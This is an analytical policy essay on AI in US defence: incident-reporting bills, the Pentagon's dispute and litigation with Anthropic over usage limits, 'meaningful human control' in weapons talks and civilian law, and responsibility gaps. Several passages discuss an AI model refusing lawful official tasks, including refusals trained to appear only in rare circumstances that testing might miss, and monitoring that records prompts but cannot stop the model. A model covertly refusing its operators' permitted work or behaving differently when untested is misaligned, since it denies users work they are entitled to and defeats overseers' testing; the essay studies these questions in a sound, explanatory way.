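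Full immunity would be a mistake, however, because a supplier could report a dangerous defect and then insist that the Pentagon keep buying the product. A better compromise, modeled on military safety investigations, would have the Pentagon promise not to use a report as evidence of poor performance but leave it free to suspend the tool and test it.

### Where the bills stand

The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran. The House debate rules also provided for attaching the bill to a disputed voter identification measure before it went to the Senate. AI reporting did not cause either dispute.

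The Senate committee's bill, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), has been before the full Senate since 15 June. Democrats blocked it in July, and the Senate has not passed it. Staff nevertheless began reconciling it with the House bill in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. In mid-November the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees were preparing to negotiate the remaining differences. The analysis lists total spending, Iran and several procurement rules as the main disputes, but not AI incident reporting. Absence from that list may help the reporting clauses survive, though negotiators can also drop a minor clause without much public argument.

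Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December towards passing a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Thune thought the defence bill had "come together" well enough to pass if it had a legislative vehicle. But negotiations continued, and Thune said the text might appear that weekend. No agreed text had been released by 4 December, so the outcome for the House programme and the Senate repository was still unknown.

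Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, which gave both parties a reason to settle. In Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), Republican senator John Kennedy said the spending talks were "90% there", with the White House still to respond. However, according to Legal 500, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, doubted that Trump would sign a compromise defence bill.

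The two company bills are at an earlier stage. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee when Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June, and she and Banks proposed their joint bill in October. Either could pass separately, but Legal 500 expects the final defence bill to be one of the main ways to pass national security provisions that cannot pass alone. Any proposal that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

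## The Anthropic dispute and use limits set by contract

Congress could use defence contracts to make suppliers report problems, as the Gillibrand and Banks bills propose. Suppliers can also use contracts to limit what armed forces do with their products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare in its terms for the US Defense Department. In 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and excluded the company from its supply chain when it refused.

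The limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with its models. Developers write these policies mainly for civilian customers. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is a system's instructions for use, which deployers must follow. When a developer sells to an army, the developer's policy can become a military rule without any legislature or ministry adopting it.

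### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial policy. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Its limits on weapons were stricter than those in Directive 3000.09, which allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass senior review.

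In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

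Hegseth met the company's leaders on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called their concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

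Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the department already used Claude widely for critical work such as intelligence analysis. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

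The formal decisions were narrower. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that let the department exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the resulting letter as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, was still negotiating with Amodei and emailed him about draft contract language, saying, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

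### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's newer name.

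| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation lawful |

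Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It also held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

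The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Judge Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, enforce the policy by technical means, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. The Washington majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

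Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different times. Anthropic can train refusals into a model before delivery but cannot add them afterwards. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov, the national security version, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The main remaining risk is therefore the next version. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, which should reveal crude refusals. They are less certain to find a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a real attack.

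The evidence that Claude had refused official work was thin. In 2025 Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to the California record, the dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned that use to a software vendor. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

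Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the Washington judges also worried about unpredictability at the May hearing. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao. But every large language model is a black box, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. If unpredictability were enough to justify excluding a model, the department could exclude any of them.

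The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

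For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider bans. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer instructs them in writing to do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The same law-firm note gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all its work with the company.

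### The department's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company whose terms they dislike. Even people who support Anthropic's two limits have reason to worry that a company set them, because another supplier could use the same power to forbid help with missile defence or to favour one party's foreign policy.

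If every supplier set its own limits, an officer would also have to know which company's model each tool used and what that company prohibited. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless to a crew with seconds to respond to a missile.

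Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection seems right for a system that a commander has come to depend on. A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, whereas a refusal to sign a contract gives the department time to find an alternative. That risk is also a reason to settle the limits before deployment, as the two sides were trying to do.

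### The company's case

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. A developer that has tested a model extensively may know more than the buyer about where it fails, and it can refuse to vouch for the model in a particular use without trying to control military operations.

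But a rope maker does not usually forbid rescuers from overloading the rope in an emergency, and Anthropic's policy did forbid the use. The department could reply that it can test Claude itself and decide what risk to accept. Still, a seller that expects its product to kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the buyer accepts the risk, because others would suffer too.

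On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records of people's movements, purchases and public posts. In the past it could not have hired enough analysts to read them all, which protected people even where the law did not. A model could combine the records into a profile of each person without any single step clearly breaking the law.

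"All lawful uses" also limits weapons less than the phrase suggests. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier that agreed to all lawful uses under the 2023 version would also be agreeing to whatever a later version allowed, unless the contract provided otherwise.

The two limits therefore need different solutions. Anthropic and the department could have agreed on tests for the weapons limit and lifted it for particular tasks once a model passed, but no test can settle how much the government should know about its citizens. Congress has a much better claim than a company to decide that, and how much autonomy weapons may have, as the Senate's defence bill now tries to do. But until Congress acts, removing a supplier's limit leaves the decision with the agency that wants to use the system.

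This does not settle whether the designation was justified. Judge Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and she found nothing in the record about any less intrusive measures it had considered. The Washington majority, however, accepted that no such measure was reasonably available. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

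### Terms for other suppliers

As the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In a memo to staff, later published by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. The effectiveness of any such layer depends on whether it can block a prohibited use or only record it, and whether the customer can turn it off.

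The department reached agreements with other AI companies in May 2026, four months after Hegseth's order on contract language. If officials followed the order, these agreements do not let a supplier forbid a lawful use, which is the main difference from Anthropic's earlier terms.

A contract with an "any lawful use" clause can still include some other safeguards. It could require new tests before the department gives a model a more dangerous task, or let engineers with security clearances investigate failures. A promise of human control "where law and policy require it" would add much less, because it would only repeat the department's existing duties and would weaken whenever the department relaxed its policy.

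Safeguards trained into the model pose a harder problem. After the Washington ruling, a supplier that accepts the clause but delivers a model that refuses some lawful military tasks could face the same charge of manipulation that Anthropic faced. Listing the known refusals in the contract would be safer for both sides, because the department could then decide whether to accept them before relying on the model.

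### What a contract can enforce

A contractual limit binds the parties and, if the contract passes the terms on, their subcontractors. In this dispute, the companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work. The limit does not apply if the Pentagon uses a different model for the same activity, whereas a statute on autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier's software.

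A contractual limit applies as soon as the prohibited use begins, whereas the AI Act's rules on serious incidents apply only after harm occurs. But the parties need to define the prohibited use precisely. Suppose an analyst uses Claude to search the messages of 50 people suspected of spying, then adds everyone who has contacted them, and ends up with 20,000 names. "Mass surveillance" must start somewhere between those two searches, and if the contract does not specify where, the user will decide.

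The weakest part of limits set by contract is checking compliance. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring cannot stop the model. If a unit broke the terms on a classified network, the company would probably learn of it only from an official, a contractor or a leak. Asking questions is also risky, as Michael's memorandum listed the executive's query about the overseas operation among the reasons to distrust the company.

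Limits trained into the model don't depend on anyone outside seeing what happens, but they can fail when the prompt doesn't reveal how the answer will be used. A model may refuse a direct request to choose people to kill, yet answer another program's query about whether an image shows a lorry. If that program then launches a missile, the model has helped an autonomous weapon. Someone with access to the whole system would have to check how its parts work together. Both sides could agree to let a cleared inspector from outside the unit do this and report breaches without disclosing operations.

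If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, taken legal action or refused to supply the next model, but it could not have switched off the one in use. An American whose data Claude had analysed would not have been a party to the contract and would probably never have known about it. The department had far more power in the relationship. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company estimated the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and argued in its rehearing petition that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

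A buyer can also end the limits by changing supplier. If the department replaced Claude with a model sold for all lawful uses, the old prohibitions would no longer apply, even if the staff, data and screens stayed the same. Switching is difficult, and even Hegseth allowed six months for it. That difficulty gives a supplier some influence, but only until a rival's model is good enough.

A supplier with an unusually capable model has more bargaining power. In April, after Judge Lin had suspended the wider bans, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

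## Meaningful human control, from weapons talks to civilian law

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was a private version of what campaigners had demanded of governments since 2013. They want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", which means that a person has real, not just nominal, control over what a system does. Philosophers have since applied the idea to cars and hospitals, and civilian law now contains very similar phrases, though only some of them came from the weapons debate.

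### The campaigners' proposal

Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty clause on weapons reviews, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. The group asked what that promise required, and called for meaningful human control over each attack.

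Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the reasoning in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). Almost everyone would reject a weapon that used force with no human control, and would deny that someone controls a weapon by pressing a button whenever a computer prompts them, with no idea of what is happening. The acceptable minimum must be higher than that, and "meaningful" stands for the minimum that governments still have to define.

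Supporters of meaningful human control usually want commanders to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to predict an attack's effects. A commander who sends a drone after vehicles with hot engines, for example, should know whether farmers are driving tractors nearby. This knowledge can go out of date within hours, so supporters also want limits on the attack's duration and area. Many also want someone to be able to call off the attack. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) also calls for proper testing of the weapon and training of its operators.

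### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In these talks, the United States objected to the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", most fully in a 2018 working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

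The American paper distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment about the use of force. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with very little judgment. A guided missile that corrects its own course gives the operator less control but may be more likely to hit the commander's intended target. The paper also argues that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon.

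The example of the reflexive operator does little to weaken the campaigners' case, because Moyes had already ruled out that kind of control. The argument about guided missiles is stronger, because it shows that more manual control can mean more civilian deaths. But the choice between "judgment" and "control" also has practical consequences. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, as Directive 3000.09 allows, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still influence the weapon afterwards.

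### From the rolling text to November 2026

The Dutch chair of the UN expert group tried to satisfy both camps with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase appeared in a "rolling text", a draft the chair had been revising since 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, delegations were still debating what the words meant, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports.

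The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gave the phrase some practical content. States should:

- keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- make the effects predictable and controllable, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during use;
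- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

A drone that has lost its radio link would still satisfy the last measure if it can shut itself down. The December text also asked states to reduce automation bias, and it used firmer wording on incidents. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, but the reports would not go to any outside body.

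By July 2026 the chair had turned the text into a draft report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) endorsed the draft as a basis for a treaty but asked to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank stays military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying its ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike.

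The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays these details from a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The two delegations reportedly removed a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets before an attack, along with language on predictable and reliable operation. References to explainability and traceability also disappeared. The report still treats human judgment and control as necessary for complying with the law, but it no longer includes several measures that would have let anyone check whether that judgment and control existed. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient basis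 for negotiations.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, but the final version covers weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, software in a targeting network might count as part of a weapon merely because it can help identify a target, and states might then have to include it in weapons reviews. The definition applies only if the combination can also engage the target without an operator's intervention, so it would normally exclude a tool whose advice an officer must approve.

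The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported at the start of the conference.

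The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the viewpoint of an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

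The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters a binding treaty remained possible and called the outcome a "significant achievement". That seems generous, since the states that blocked a mandate to negotiate can also block whatever the group produces. Løvold wants willing states to work outside the CCW. States did this for landmines, and WGCU points out that the United States never ratified the resulting treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles. Armies probably would not give up autonomous drones as readily, because they expect these weapons to become more useful.

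### Tracking and tracing

Engineers who wanted to design for meaningful human control needed a definition of it, even though diplomats could leave it undefined. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for what a machine does.

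They adapted a theory of people's responsibility for their own actions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On this theory, responsibility requires "guidance control" but not the ability to have acted otherwise. Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons. A shoplifter who would stop on seeing a police officer meets this condition, while someone with an irresistible compulsion does not. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out an urge that a hypnotist planted.

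Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a system of people, machines and institutions, and replace its two parts with their own conditions.

**Tracking** requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by changing the facts. If a school bus takes the tank's place, the reason to attack is gone. A weapon that only detects large warm vehicles will fire anyway, so it does not track human reasons.

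**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to know, or be in a position to know, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button or to be able to intervene at the last moment. A system could meet both without an operator, and having an attentive operator doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2003 the Patriot crew approved the launch against the British Tornado, but the software's criteria were based on the aircraft's flight path, not on whether it was hostile. The crew lacked the information to make up for this, so the crew and software together failed the tracking condition.

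### A car and an emergency department

Suppose a driver-assistance system steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver must watch the road. A ball rolls into the street and a child stands at the kerb. A careful driver would slow down, but the software detects a clear lane and keeps its speed. By itself, the software fails to track an obvious human reason to slow down. The car and driver together can still track it if the driver is watching and brakes.

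Drivers often won't be watching, because the system works well for long enough that their attention fades. An engineer therefore cannot meet the tracking condition by assuming an ideal driver, just as an army cannot meet it by assuming an ideal Patriot crew. Better designs might slow the car near schools or check where the driver is looking.

Tracing can fail in the same car. The driver has accepted responsibility by agreeing to the terms of use, but may believe from the advertising that the car drives itself. The engineers know what it cannot do but regard the driver as responsible. Nobody has both kinds of understanding. A court could still convict someone, as one did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but a conviction does not show that the person had meaningful control.

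The medical case is a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency. The relevant reason for treating one patient before another is medical need, but a tool can appear to track need while tracking something else. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a real example in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, not for emergency triage. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at a given score Black patients were considerably sicker. The paper estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

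A nurse who reads every score would probably not notice such a pattern, because each score looks plausible alone. The hospital or the developer has to check for it by comparing scores with later outcomes across thousands of patients.

To meet the tracing condition, the hospital might appoint a senior doctor who has studied the tool's errors, chose the threshold for urgent treatment and accepts responsibility for it. If this doctor leaves and the supplier then updates the model, the hospital may no longer meet the condition, even though nothing changes on the nurses' screens. The hospital should therefore name a successor and repeat the evaluation after each update.

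The account is less helpful when reasons conflict. A driver wants to arrive on time, while pedestrians want slower cars. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by their distance from the action, from a driver's intention to overtake to the aims of society. This clarifies whose reasons a designer has considered, but someone must still decide which should prevail. The conflict is sharper in war, because a weapon that perfectly tracks its commander's reasons may be carrying out an unlawful order.

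### Human involvement in data protection law

European data protection law regulated automated decisions long before the debate over autonomous weapons. A 1978 French statute barred courts from basing assessments of a person's behaviour on automated processing, and the EU extended the idea in a 1995 directive. The European Commission's explanation of its 1992 draft in effect described automation bias, warning that people may attach too much importance to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility.

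The present rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

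A lender could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal and claiming that a person had decided. In *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators, wrote that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

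Courts have applied the rule to arrangements that resemble military decision support. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a dispute over driver accounts that Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

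The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas in data protection law, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employer's recruiters really do review the rankings, candidates get better decisions but lose that article's specific rights, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. Employers therefore have a reason to overstate how much human involvement there is.

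The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22, so a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The Act does not set a minimum review time or a test of the reviewer's competence. It lets the government specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement, so a minister could make the standard clearer or weaker.

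Although the Act defines human involvement more explicitly than earlier British law did, it requires such involvement less often. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Tight restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

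One provision for the police is worth considering when drafting defence rules. A police force can withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation or national security, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The American security framework of 2024 required no such reconsideration for travellers it left uninformed.

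### What reached Article 14

The best evidence that the weapons concept entered EU civilian policy is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission. The statement notes that meaningful human control began as a principle for limiting future weapons and recommends it for AI more widely. Van den Hoven was a member of the group.

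The Commission then asked a separate expert group to build on this work. That group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) has a chapter on human agency and oversight, and distinguishes between a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". It notes that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said the requirements for high-risk systems derived from these guidelines.

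The link between the weapons debate and the advisers whose work led to Article 14 is documented, but the concept changed along the way. Article 14 does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Its stop button requirement has an older precedent in machinery safety, and its warning about automation bias reflects decades of research on pilots and other operators. It has no equivalent of tracing, which would require a person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

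| Civilian text | Wording | Link to the weapons debate |
|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics, 2018 | "Meaningful Human Control" | Documented; the statement names the origin |
| GDPR guidelines, 2018 | "Meaningful" oversight, not a token gesture | None documented; the rule descends from French law of 1978 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | None documented; it follows data protection practice |
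| AI Act, Article 14 | People can "effectively" oversee the system | Indirect, through two groups of advisers |

The weapons debate may have influenced the data protection wording without leaving a record, since "meaningful human control" was a common phrase by 2017. But regulators who wanted to stop sham reviews could easily have chosen "meaningful" without that influence.

### Can anyone enforce it?

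Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase attracted wide support partly because states had not agreed on what it meant. A government can endorse it and keep building a weapon that another government thinks it forbids. An engineer also can't use it to decide whether a reviewer needs ten seconds or ten minutes.

Law relies on many open terms, so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection. "Reasonable care" meant little until courts had applied it to thousands of accidents. The Amsterdam judges did not need a minimum number of minutes to find Uber's review inadequate. They could reach that finding because drivers could sue, the company had to produce evidence and the court could rule against it. Under the text the UN group has discussed, each state would judge its own weapons. "Meaningful" is therefore much easier to enforce in a dispute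 about a driver's account than in one about a drone strike.

*Meaningful Human Control* (2022), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, proposes four properties meant to make the concept usable for designers. First, designers should define the situations in which a system may operate, including the moral limits. Second, people and the system should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's roles. Third, people who carry responsibility should have the ability and authority to match it. Fourth, it should be possible to link the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The paper sets no threshold for meeting these properties, but an auditor could look for evidence of each, for example by comparing a reviewer's job description with what the software lets that reviewer change.

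The limits in the UN's December text are easier to measure. An investigator with the logs can tell whether a drone stayed within five square kilometres, flew for no more than 30 minutes and attacked no more than two targets. But a commander could keep to all three limits and still send the drone over a valley that nobody had checked for civilians. To find out whether the commander understood the risk, the investigator would also need to know what information the commander had before launch and how accurately the unit had predicted the effects of earlier attacks.

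## Who answers for harm, from command responsibility to product liability

An investigator with complete records may still find that nobody did anything obviously wrong. For example, a drone might hit a farmer's tractor even though the commander checked the valley and the engineers tested the software. Under military law, the question is who in the chain of command is to blame, while under civilian law the manufacturer often has to pay. Scholars in each field have proposed borrowing from the other.

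### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the usual name to the problem of assigning responsibility for machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. A lift manufacturer who fits a thin cable, for example, can predict that it will snap. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so Matthias concludes that neither is responsible. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

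Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when a robot does it.

It is hard to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, because the army accepted that risk by using it. The programmers also have less control over the result the more the aircraft decides for itself. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't punish for what their grown-up children do.

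Sparrow thinks it is fair to hold a commanding officer responsible for harm done by existing weapons, because the officer took the risk of sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. Putting the machine on trial makes no sense either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

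Sparrow adds the premise that in a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using weapons for which nobody can fairly answer would be unethical.

Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but not completely. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how much to blame the pilot who relied on it. The same question arises for an officer who follows a targeting program's advice.

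### Blame for the decision to deploy

Sparrow assumes a lot by giving his robot its own goals and reasons. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is closer to the artillery shell he discusses than to that robot. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, calls his argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

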